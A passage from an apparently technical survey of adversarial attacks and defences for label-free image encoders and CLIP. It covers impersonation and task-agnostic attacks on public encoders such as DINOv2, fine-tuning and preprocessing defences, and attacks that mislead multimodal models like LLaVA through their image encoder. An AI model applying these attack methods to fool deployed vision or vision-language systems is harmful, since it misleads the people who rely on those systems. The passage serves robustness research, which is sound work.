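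Several papers also report accuracy in ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls for networks trained in the ℓ∞ ball, and some of these figures can't be true robust accuracies. Wahed and colleagues report that one version of SwARo had 42.02% accuracy in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25 and 47.86% in a ball of radius 0.5. The larger ball contains every image in the smaller one, so true robust accuracy can't be higher in it, and the attack at 0.5 must have missed many adversarial examples. Their figures for ACL also rise slightly, from 75.00% to 75.45%.

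This casts doubt on the claim that label-free training protects especially well against unfamiliar attacks. RoCL lost 2.6 points when Kim and colleagues doubled the ℓ2 radius, while supervised adversarial training lost 13. RoCL may be that stable, but a badly tuned attack would produce the same pattern.

Wahed and colleagues also report that SwARo does better than RoCL and ACL under several other attacks. Under BIM, which is roughly PGD without the random start, accuracy was 45.78% for SwARo, 42.35% for ACL and 37.07% for RoCL. But accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure for each network is the tightest bound. The lower of the BIM and PGD results is 41.39% for ACL, 37.33% for SwARo and 37.07% for RoCL.

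Later papers have not always tested robustness more carefully. *C-LEAD* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sur, 2025) pre-trains an encoder to match clean images with copies attacked by PGD and by Carlini and Wagner's method, then adds a linear classifier. It reports 68.67% accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which would be well above AdvCL, but only 55.28% for the same network under single-step FGSM. A properly run PGD attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 55.28%. The paper's undefended networks also kept 12–16% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03, while Kim and colleagues' undefended network kept 0.00% at almost the same budget. The comparison with other methods also mixes ResNets of three sizes.

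Randomness at test time doesn't make RoCL more robust either. Kim and colleagues averaged the representations of 30 random views of each test image, which raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points. But under an attack designed for this kind of randomness, accuracy was 33.24%, seven points lower than plain RoCL's accuracy under PGD.

### What the training costs

Label-free adversarial training is slow, because contrastive learning already needs many epochs and the attacks lengthen each one. Kim and colleagues trained RoCL for 1,000 epochs in 41.7 hours on two RTX 2080 graphics cards, using a small network and 32 × 32 images, although they note that 500 epochs were enough for good results. Yu and colleagues measured 182 seconds per epoch for AdvCL on two faster V100 cards, or about 20 hours for 400 epochs. Their stripped-down version with the new loss took 101 seconds per epoch, or 11 hours, and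 was about as accurate. AdvCL overfitted badly at 1,000 epochs and did better at 400.

For a single, fully labelled dataset, ACL pre-training takes much more computation than it saves. After pre-training, Jiang and colleagues' network reached 47.38% robust accuracy with one epoch of adversarial fine-tuning, while a network starting from random weights needed 74 more epochs to reach the same accuracy. But the pre-training took 1,000 epochs, each with five-step attacks. The final gain of 3.5 points may still justify the pre-training for someone who needs the extra robustness.

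The computation required is easier to justify if many tasks share one encoder. According to Yu and colleagues, training a linear probe is often ten times faster than conventional adversarial training. They moved an AdvCL encoder from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. An adversarially trained probe gave 38.84% robust accuracy and fine-tuning the whole network gave 38.78%, so the faster method lost no robustness.

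How well robustness transfers depends on the pre-training images. Kim and colleagues pre-trained a RoCL encoder on CIFAR-100 and trained a linear probe on it for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack was only 18.62%, less than half that of the encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10. An earlier supervised method reached 17.70% on the same transfer with a larger network.

Kim and colleagues point out that label-free training could in principle use far more images than anyone could label, but in their main comparison they trained the supervised and label-free networks on the same number of images. Qi and Shah suggest that most of this work uses small images because attacking every pixel of high-resolution images takes a great deal of computation on a dataset the size of ImageNet.

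## How can an encoder be attacked by someone who does not know its task?

Training a good encoder takes a lot of computation, so many developers download a public one and train only a small classifier on top. The classifier may be private, but an attacker can download the same encoder and compute its gradients. Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe an *impersonation attack* that needs no access to the classifier. The attacker changes a photograph of a cat, within its ε-ball, until the encoder maps it to nearly the same vector as a photograph of a dog. The classifier receives only this vector, so it will probably label the image "dog".

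### Two distance losses

Let d(r, r′) be a distance between two vectors, usually the straight-line distance. The attacker can push the image's vector away from its starting point:

max over x + δ ∈ B(x, ε) of d(f(x + δ), f(x))

Or they can pull it towards the vector of a chosen image:

min over x + δ ∈ B(x, ε) of d(f(x + δ), f(x_target))

Neither loss needs labels or negatives, so, unlike with a contrastive loss, the result doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. Both losses also work on any encoder, however its owner trained it.

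The untargeted attack can't start at x. The distance there is zero, which is the lowest value it can have, and the attacker wants to raise it. For the squared distance, the gradient with respect to δ is

2Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x))

where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at x + δ. When δ = 0, the bracket is zero and so is the gradient, which leaves PGD without a direction. A random start inside the ball solves this. For the one-step version, Petrov and Kwiatkowska compute the gradient after adding a tiny random perturbation. The targeted attack doesn't have this problem, because f(x) and f(x_target) differ from the start.

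### How far is too far?

We can interpret a distance between two vectors only by comparing it with something else. If we multiply every output of an encoder by 10, all distances grow tenfold, yet a linear classifier with weights a tenth as large gives exactly the same answers. A shift of 5 could therefore be large for one encoder and small for another. Even within one encoder, it might move an image's vector past thousands of others in a crowded region but past none in a sparse one.

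Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore compare each shift with the distances between ordinary images. Their *universal quantile* is the share of random image pairs whose vectors are no further apart than the distance the attack has moved the vector. Three other measures also account for crowding. Here x̂ is the image in B(x, ε) whose vector is furthest from f(x), and x→x′ is the image in B(x, ε) whose vector is closest to f(x′).

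- *Breakaway risk* is the chance that an attacked image ends up closer to a random other image than to its own original: P[ d(f(x̂), f(x′)) < d(f(x̂), f(x)) ].
- *Nearest-neighbour accuracy* is the share of attacked images for which no other image in the dataset is closer than the original. It is the share of x with d(f(x̂), f(x)) ≤ d(f(x̂), f(x′)) for every x′ ≠ x.
- *Overlap risk* is the chance that an image is closer to a disguised version of another image than to a disguised version of itself: P[ d(f(x), f(x′→x)) < d(f(x), f(x→x′)) ].

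Suppose the vectors of a cat image and a dog image are 10 apart. An attack on the dog image moves its vector to within 3 of the cat's original vector, and an attack on the cat image moves its vector 6 away from that original. The original cat is now closer to the altered dog than to the altered cat, so the pair counts towards overlap risk.

An encoder can have a breakaway risk far below 1% and still have a nearest-neighbour accuracy of zero, because a single closer image is enough to fail the nearest-neighbour test. In a dataset of 100,000 images, a breakaway risk of 0.25% means that, on average, about 250 other images are closer to the attacked image than its original is.

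### No standard encoder was best

Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured six label-free ResNet-50 encoders on PASS, a collection of photographs without people. They also ran the impersonation attack on pairs of cats and dogs, using only images that a linear probe classified correctly before the attack. The impersonation rate is the average of the rates at which cats passed as dogs and dogs passed as cats.

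| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Universal quantile, 5 steps | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixPro | 0.190% | 39.7% | 14.4% | 86.7% |
| AMDIM | 0.414% | 34.3% | 81.3% | 91.0% |
| SimCLR v2 | 0.039% | 45.6% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 0.146% | 40.7% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| MoCo, altered negatives | 0.211% | 93.5% | 46.8% | 85.6% |
| MoCo v2 | 0.254% | 91.8% | 65.1% | 76.4% |

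Lower is better in every column, and no encoder is best in all of them. AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk but the highest breakaway risk. The label-free measures also predict impersonation poorly. Impersonation is easiest on AMDIM, despite its low overlap risk, and hardest on MoCo v2, whose overlap risk is over 90%.

Most of these measurements come from short attacks. The budget for the first three columns was 0.05, but each step changed a pixel value by only 0.001, so five steps could move it at most 0.005 from its random starting point. After 50 steps, the universal quantile was 99.9% for all six encoders. PixPro's advantage at five steps therefore shows only that the attack takes longer to work on it.

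Doubling the budget from 0.05 to 0.10 hardly changed the results, and sometimes the attack did slightly worse. With 50 steps, the targeted attack on MoCo v2 left a median of 20.5% of the original distance to the target at 0.05 and 21.9% at 0.10. The smallest achievable distance can't be higher in the larger ball, so the attacks must have stopped well short of the worst image.

### Fine-tuning MoCo v2 on label-free attacks

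Petrov and Kwiatkowska then trained MoCo v2 for ten more epochs on a mixture of clean and attacked images. They made three versions, one for each of the two distance losses and one using a batch-wise attack on MoCo's contrastive loss.

| | Original | Targeted distance | Untargeted distance | Batch-wise contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of a linear probe | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
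| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Impersonation, 10 steps | 62.8% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Impersonation, 50 steps | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

The contrastive version has the best label-free scores and the lowest clean accuracy. It looks more than twice as safe as the original against a three-step attack, but at 50 steps the difference is only 4.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning mainly slowed the attack down, which hardly protects a public encoder, because the attacker can run it on their own computer and take as many steps as they like.

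An overlap risk of 0% also greatly overstates an encoder's safety. The estimate comes from 1,000 pairs of images and an attack of ten small steps. An impersonator doesn't need overlap, since the cat's vector only has to cross the classifier's boundary, which may be far from any dog's vector.

Fine-tuning did triple the certified accuracy of probes at an ℓ2 radius of 0.935 when Petrov and Kwiatkowska certified them by randomised smoothing. But that region is small. At 224 × 224 pixels, the largest ℓ∞ ball it contains has a radius of only about 0.6/255.

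They also found that 50-step attacks on the fine-tuned encoders left visible, meaningful distortions, some resembling features of the target animal, while attacks on the original encoder looked like noise. They suggest that a human checker could spot the distortions. This is plausible, but they show example pictures rather than testing it with people.

### One perturbation, several tasks

Later attacks show how much damage one altered image can do when several systems share an encoder. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) attacks DINOv2, a public encoder trained without labels. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and produces one vector for each patch (a *patch token*) and one for the whole image (the *class token*). The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the original and altered images' vectors,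 after subtracting the average vector of a set of training images from each.

Pulfer and colleagues used 50 steps and changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. They also fixed the average distortion at 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of only about 2.5/255. Their pseudocode starts at the original image, where the gradient should be zero, so the first change must come from rounding errors or some detail of the code.

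They compared this attack with ordinary attacks that use the classifier or the segmentation model. (Segmentation labels every pixel, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.) These are the results for the smallest DINOv2 model:

| What the attack targets | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
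| Patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| The classifier's output | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| The segmentation model's output | 40.6% | 9.2 |

An attacker who disrupts the patch tokens does nearly as much damage to each task as an attacker who knows the task. The attack designed for segmentation transfers less well to classification, where it leaves 40.6% accuracy. Image retrieval, which finds pictures of the same building, is also vulnerable. Its average precision on the easy queries fell from 82.1% to 0.6%, and even with the largest DINOv2 model it fell from 85.2% to 7.4%. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) extends the approach by attacking the transformer's attention mechanism, which mixes information between patches, as well as its output vectors.

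In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make a classifier give a specific wrong answer. They choose a "threat image" and train a generator network to add a different perturbation to each input, so that the encoder gives every altered image nearly the same vector as the threat image. They count how often a classifier gives the altered images the same class as the threat image.

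Across ten small encoders, the attack's average success rate was almost 100% when both the generator and the classifier used CIFAR-10. It fell to 61% when the generator had trained on CIFAR-10 but the task was to recognise animals in a different dataset. The paper's definition leaves the norm and the size of ε open, so we can't compare these rates with results at a known ℓ∞ budget. The impersonation attack had already made targeted attacks on pre-trained encoders in 2022, although the paper presents its own attack as the first to do so.

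Lei and colleagues also compared losses. With straight-line distance, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was at least 99.98% for all six encoders. With the contrastive loss InfoNCE, it was about 11%, hardly better than chance with ten classes. They point out that the attack moves every image to the same target, so there are no natural negatives to push away from.

### If the developer changes the encoder

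The developer may have changed the public encoder that an attacker uses to prepare images. Pulfer and colleagues tested this on ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% with the original DINOv2 and only 10.4% after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 92.4%.

Lei and colleagues found almost the opposite. After they fine-tuned all the weights of six encoders on STL-10, their targeted attack still worked 84–100% of the time. They think the weights barely changed, which would explain the difference, since fine-tuning on ImageNet, a far larger dataset, would probably change them more. The networks, image sizes and budgets also differ between the studies, so it isn't clear how much fine-tuning a developer would need. Even when full fine-tuning works, it stops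 only adversarial images made on the old encoder, and someone who obtains the new weights can use them to make new ones.

### Recent defences

Adversarial fine-tuning, which Petrov and Kwiatkowska used, can defend an encoder but can also lower its clean accuracy. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) report in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* that an earlier method, Gen-AF, raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% and lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

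The loss isn't inevitable on every task. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies the FARE fine-tuning method to DINO and DINOv2, and reports that the robust encoders' image similarity scores match human judgments more closely, even without an attack. *LORE* (2025) compares its own fine-tuning method with FARE on DINOv2 at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. It finds that DINOv2 can become much more robust than CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, at the same budget.

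Lei, Yang and Zhang try to avoid the loss of clean accuracy with a defence called ZePAD, which combines three networks. Two are public encoders that were pre-trained differently and then adversarially fine-tuned, and the third is trained only on the developer's clean images. ZePAD weights their outputs by each network's confidence. For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 93.57% with ZePAD and 93.34% without it. But one encoder lost 3.8 points, so "zero sacrifice" holds only on average.

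ZePAD raised average clean accuracy on pictures of house numbers from 66.41% to 94.59%. Much of that gain probably comes from training a network on the task's images rather than from the defence. Under the threat model, the attacker makes the adversarial images using public encoders, so the results give little evidence about an attacker who has the developer's three networks.

Another approach leaves the encoder unchanged and processes the image first. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer et al., 2026) rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. If a value of 0.3 becomes 0.5, the method subtracts the excess of 0.2 from neighbouring pixels that it hasn't processed yet, so the average brightness stays about the same. It then blurs the result.

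They tested this on DINOv2 at 3/255, using an attack called SIA that averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image. Their classification attacks had full access to the classifier, so this attacker knew more than an impersonator would. The last column gives the worst result when the attacker also simulated the reduction to a few levels:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | SIA | SIA with simulated levels |
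|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.39% | – |
| Blur | 90.83% | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.74% | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| Dithering, then blur | 90.83% | 79.55% | 77.33% |

Blurring alone provides most of the protection. For retrieval, Belousov and colleagues used a label-free attack on cosine similarity. Without a defence, the attack cut average precision from 84.46% to 0.63%. With both dithering and blur, average precision under attack was 71.66%, or 70.83% when the attacker simulated the levels.

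These are large improvements, but the adaptive attack was probably too weak. As described, the attacker simulated the colour levels but not the blur, although blurring is smooth and easy to include in the gradient. When the attacker simulated the levels at every step, even the undefended model kept 91.61% accuracy, so that version of the attack had stopped working. The true robust accuracy may be well below 77%.

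### Does a robust classifier need stable representations?

A single classifier's answer can stay the same even when an attack changes the encoder's output. Suppose a linear probe sorts vectors of 2,048 numbers into ten classes. Its answer depends only on the differences between the class scores, which depend on at most nine independent directions. An attack could move the vector any distance in the other 2,039 directions without changing the answer. This is why Petrov and Kwiatkowska call stable representations a "stronger requirement" than robust classification.

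If an attack moves an image's vector at all, some linear classifier will change its answer, because a flat boundary can be drawn between the old position and the new one. An encoder that was safe for every possible classifier would therefore have to give the same vector throughout the ε-ball. A real classifier keeps its answer as long as the vector moves less than its distance from the boundary, but that distance depends on the task, which the encoder's owner may not know.

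Stability isn't enough for a useful classifier either. An encoder that gives every image the same vector is perfectly stable, but a classifier built on it would give every image the same answer. By the definitions above, the encoder would have breakaway and overlap risks of 0% and a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 100%, because no other image is strictly closer. Petrov and Kwiatkowska recommend reporting probe accuracy alongside their measures, which would expose such an encoder.

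Even when probe accuracy is good, an encoder with a better stability score can produce a classifier that is easier to fool. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also fine-tuned MoCo v3, a transformer, on batch-wise contrastive attacks. Its overlap risk fell from 62.8% to 4.4%, and its probe accuracy fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%. But the success rate of impersonation attacks at 50 steps rose from 90.2% to 95.4%. They suggest that the fine-tuning may have been too gentle.

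## What changes when images are compared with captions?

Unlike the encoders in the previous section, CLIP can classify images without a probe trained on labelled images, because it compares each image with sentences. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors with the same number of entries, so cosine similarity can compare a photograph with a sentence.

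An attacker can reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy to almost zero with an ℓ∞ perturbation of ε = 1/255. Adversarial fine-tuning restores a good part of that accuracy, even on kinds of images absent from the fine-tuning data, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

### From captions to classes

CLIP's training loss is like SimCLR's, with captions in place of second views. In a batch of N image-caption pairs, the first term compares each image with all N captions, treating its own caption as the positive and the other N − 1 as negatives. The second term compares each caption with all N images in the same way, and the loss is the average of the two terms. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs and learned the temperature τ during training, with a minimum of 0.01.

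To turn CLIP into a classifier, the user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and runs each through the text encoder. CLIP predicts the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. This is *zero-shot* classification, because nobody trains the model on those classes. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

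Let f be the image encoder and t_k the text vector for class k, scaled to length 1. An untargeted attacker then solves

max over x′ ∈ B(x, ε) of −log [ exp(cos(f(x′), t_y)/τ) / sum over k of exp(cos(f(x′), t_k)/τ) ]

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the text vectors as class weights. Unlike SimCLR's weights, these stay the same for every image. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as synthesising a linear classifier. The correct caption serves as the label y, so FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack all work without modification.

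Here is an invented example with three classes and τ = 0.01, for a photograph of a dog:

| | Similarity to "dog" | To "wolf" | To "truck" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 98.2% |
| Attacked image | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 4.7% |
| Attacked image, "wolf" not on the list | 0.24 | – | 0.15 | 99.99% |

At this temperature, changes of a few hundredths in similarity are enough to reverse the answer. The third row shows that the attack's success still depends on the comparison set, as it did with SimCLR's negatives. But the user chooses the sentences in advance and doesn't change them, so the attacker has a fixed target.

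The ε-ball limits only changes to the image. Changes to a caption can't be measured in pixel values, so a threat model that also allows text edits needs separate limits for them. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) studies attacks on both image and text, argues that defences built for altered images are inadequate against them, and trains CLIP on altered images and altered text together.

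### Attacking against the captions of a batch

An attacker can also keep CLIP's original training loss and raise it for a whole batch of captioned images. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, train on this attack:

max over δ₁, …, δ_N of L(x₁ + δ₁, …, x_N + δ_N; captions)

Each perturbation has its own budget ε, but as in Ho and Vasconcelos's batch attack, the problem doesn't split into one search per image. Here, the second term of the loss compares each caption with every image in the batch, so perturbing one image can raise the loss for another image's caption.

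The comparison set also changes with every batch, and it can again contain false negatives. If two photographs in a batch have the captions "my dog" and "a dog on the beach", both captions may fit both pictures, but moving one image towards the other's caption still counts as progress for the attack. However, captions describe far more than a list of classes does, so an attack can push an image away from "on the beach" as well as from "dog".

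### TeCoA and FARE

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed the first widely used defence, text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA). It keeps the text encoder fixed and fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked ImageNet images:

min over f of the average of [ max over x′ ∈ B(x, ε) of −log( exp(cos(f(x′), t_y)/τ) / sum over k of exp(cos(f(x′), t_k)/τ) ) ]

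Although Mao and colleagues call their method contrastive, it is Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with a frozen last layer made of sentence embeddings. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), the method works because these embeddings are frozen, whereas standard adversarial training breaks the link between images and text that zero-shot classification needs. Mao and colleagues report an average gain of over 31 points in robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

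Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, see two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its loss involves only the ImageNet class sentences, so fine-tuning can distort an image's similarity to any other sentence. And cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so fine-tuning can change lengths arbitrarily, which matters to language models that use the unscaled vector. Their own method, FARE, drops both the labels and the text:

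min over f of the average of [ max over x′ ∈ B(x, ε) of ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖₂² ]

Here f₀ is the original, frozen CLIP encoder. The inner attack resembles the untargeted distance attack on encoders, except that it measures distance from the original encoder's vector. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would have a high FARE loss, because CLIP gives different images different vectors. The ball also contains the unchanged image, so a low loss means that clean images keep roughly their old vectors and existing software can use the new encoder without retraining.

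Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an image's vector moves by a distance D, its cosine similarity to any sentence changes by at most 2D divided by the vector's original length. This holds even for sentences that weren't considered during training. But the bound is too loose to certify an answer. In the example above, where "dog" leads "wolf" by 0.04, it guarantees the answer only if the vector moves by less than 1% of its length.

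They also measured how far the vectors move, as an average squared distance from CLIP's original clean vectors on 500 ImageNet images. An attack at 4/255 moved the original encoder's vectors by 903.8. For FARE trained at 4/255, the distance was 47.6 on clean images and 81.9 under attack. For TeCoA it was 292.7 and 335.0, so most of TeCoA's distortion comes from the fine-tuning.

### Accuracy on ImageNet and on unseen datasets

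Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, with each method at two budgets. They used ten PGD steps and two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. Then they tested the encoders on ImageNet and on 13 datasets that the fine-tuning hadn't included:

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Unseen, clean | Unseen, 2/255 | Unseen, 4/255 |
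|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA at 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE at 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA at 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE at 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it trains on, and at 2/255 its clean accuracy there is higher than the original CLIP's. On unseen datasets, FARE loses about seven points less clean accuracy than TeCoA at either budget.

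FARE's advantage under attack is less clear. The averages include PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes, on which FARE trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack at 4/255. A classifier that gave every image the same answer would do about as well, so the score under attack probably doesn't reflect real robustness. Without PCAM, FARE and TeCoA trained at 4/255 average 31.0% and 30.9% on the other 12 datasets at that attack budget, so FARE's lead shrinks from the half point in the table to 0.1 points. At 2/255, FARE still leads by 3.7 points without PCAM.

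Accuracy also varies widely between datasets. Under attacks at ε = 4/255, FARE trained at the same ε keeps 74.4% accuracy on STL-10, which has ten broad classes, but only 12.7% on car models and 2.6% on aircraft models. Many of the car and aircraft classes look alike, so their text vectors are probably close together, and a small change in the image's vector can change the answer. On satellite images, FARE training lowers even clean accuracy, from 62.6% to 18.3%.

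The attacks in this comparison were fairly strong. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the first two parts of AutoAttack for 100 steps each on 1,000 images per dataset. They used the targeted version of the second part, whereas Mao and colleagues had used a weaker untargeted one. Weak attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the robust accuracy of 30–45% on unseen datasets, although the full AutoAttack might lower it somewhat.

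The training recipe also affects robust accuracy. Mao and colleagues' original TeCoA encoder was the smaller ViT-B/32, trained for ten epochs at 1/255 with only two PGD steps. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA on the same architecture with ten steps and two epochs, which raised its ImageNet accuracy at 1/255 from 35.8% to 53.2%, while its accuracy on unseen datasets stayed at 38.2%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses the improved recipe for its TeCoA baseline, but papers that compare against the original encoder may overstate their method's gain on ImageNet.

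### What later fine-tuning adds

Most successors use the original CLIP as a guide. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, were concerned that adversarial fine-tuning overfits. Their method, PMG-AFT, adds a loss term that keeps the new model's class probabilities close to the original's. AGFT goes further and replaces the labels with the original model's probabilities.

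*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compares this kind of guidance with FARE's. FARE penalises movement of the image's vector equally in every direction, even those that hardly affect its similarity to any sentence. Matching probabilities penalises movement along the differences between pairs of text vectors, and weights each pair by the product of the two classes' probabilities. In the dog example, the original probabilities are 98.2% for "dog", 1.8% for "wolf" and about 0.0002% for "truck". The dog–wolf pair therefore gets about 8,000 times the weight of the dog–truck pair, and the vector can move towards "truck" almost without penalty. Matching probabilities does not deliberately protect meanings outside the list of sentences.

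Their method, TRAG, is meant to protect such meanings. It makes small changes to the numbers that represent a sentence's words and measures how the text vector changes. If the text vector changes four times as much in one direction as in another, TRAG penalises drift of the image's vector four times as heavily in that direction. It combines the penalties from many sentences, giving more weight to sentences that fit the image.

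These are the results for ViT-B/32, averaged over 16 datasets including ImageNet. Each model trained and tested at the same budget, and each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack:

| Method | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 49.20 / 26.33 | 37.45 / 13.95 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.08 / 31.99 | 42.01 / 17.59 |
| FARE | 57.09 / 29.34 | 47.74 / 17.88 |
| AGFT | 56.35 / 33.60 | 48.97 / 21.41 |
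| TRAG | 59.60 / 35.09 | 54.55 / 22.18 |

TRAG's clearest gain is in clean accuracy at 4/255, where it leads AGFT by more than five points. Under attack, the best methods differ little. At 2/255, TRAG leads AGFT by 1.5 points, but about a third of that comes from ImageNet, which both models trained on. On the 15 unseen datasets, the lead is one point.

A lead of a few points may disappear under a different test. In Cui and colleagues' comparison at 1/255, PMG-AFT has 42.72% accuracy under attack, four points more than TeCoA or FARE. But *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), which uses AutoAttack and a slightly different set of 15 datasets, reports averages within one point of each other: 38.09% for PMG-AFT, 37.62% for TeCoA and 37.18% for FARE. The paper's own method reaches 43.85%, so fine-tuning has improved under AutoAttack as well, though only by about six points.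 The attack budget was probably very small, since undefended CLIP still had 2.69% accuracy.

### Training from scratch

Because of the computation that adversarial training requires, earlier researchers had only fine-tuned CLIP, starting from an encoder trained on clean images. Wang, Xie and colleagues instead attacked the images throughout the image encoder's pre-training, using the captions of each batch. They trained their model, ΔCLIP, on the web-scale dataset DataComp-1B, with a mixture of original and machine-written captions. The text encoder had already been trained on clean data and stayed frozen. To save computation, they used 112 × 112 pixel images and two PGD steps in the first stage, then increased these to 336 × 336 and four steps in later stages.

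| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger images | 76.6% | 0% | 71.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA at 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| FARE at 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

On ObjectNet, another collection of photographs, ΔCLIP keeps three times as much accuracy under attack as TeCoA, a far larger improvement than any fine-tuning method made over another. Its 60.0% on ImageNet is also close to the 62.12% of the best ImageNet model on RobustBench, which was trained on ImageNet labels and tested with the full AutoAttack. The two figures are comparable only if ΔCLIP was tested with an equally strong attack.

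It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from training on attacks from the start, because ΔCLIP also uses a larger encoder (ViT-H/14), larger images, different data and an additional captioning loss. It would be fairer to compare it with an encoder of the same size fine-tuned with FARE or TeCoA. ΔCLIP is also less accurate than the original CLIP on clean images from ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, where it scores 46.1% and the original scores 77.5%. A non-robust CLIP model trained on another public collection scores 46.5% there, so the training data may explain that gap better than training on attacks does.

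### Defences that leave the encoder alone

Both approaches so far change the encoder's weights. Processing each image when it arrives takes less compute. *On the Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* reports that simply adding Gaussian noise greatly improves CLIP's zero-shot robustness. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), the defender perturbs the image in a counterattack. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) aims to detect and correct attacked images without a list of classes. Prompt tuning falls between these methods and fine-tuning, since it trains a small additional input and freezes the encoders.

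Test-time defences for CLIP are hard to evaluate. If an attacker computes gradients through CLIP alone and applies the defence only afterwards, even AutoAttack will overestimate the defence's accuracy under attack. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) tests its correction with 50-step PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255, which reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.0%, but these tests are convincing only if the gradients pass through the correction. When a defence adds noise, an adaptive attacker can average gradients over many noise samples, as Zhang and colleagues did to break the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence. Until someone attacks the test-time defences for CLIP as thoroughly, their accuracy figures are weaker evidence than TeCoA's or FARE's.

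*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) evaluates a prompt-tuning method with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. This tests robustness better than a short run of PGD, but it omits the gradient-free Square Attack, which can reveal gradient masking.

### Language models that see through CLIP

Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, call CLIP a "single point of failure" because many language models that accept images use its image encoder. The language model receives only the encoder's vectors, so if an attack makes the vectors for a street resemble those for another scene, the language model will describe that other scene.

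Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. They swapped its encoder for a robust one without retraining the rest. The caption score measures agreement with captions written by people:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Caption score, clean | Caption score, 4/255 | Question answering, clean | Question answering, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
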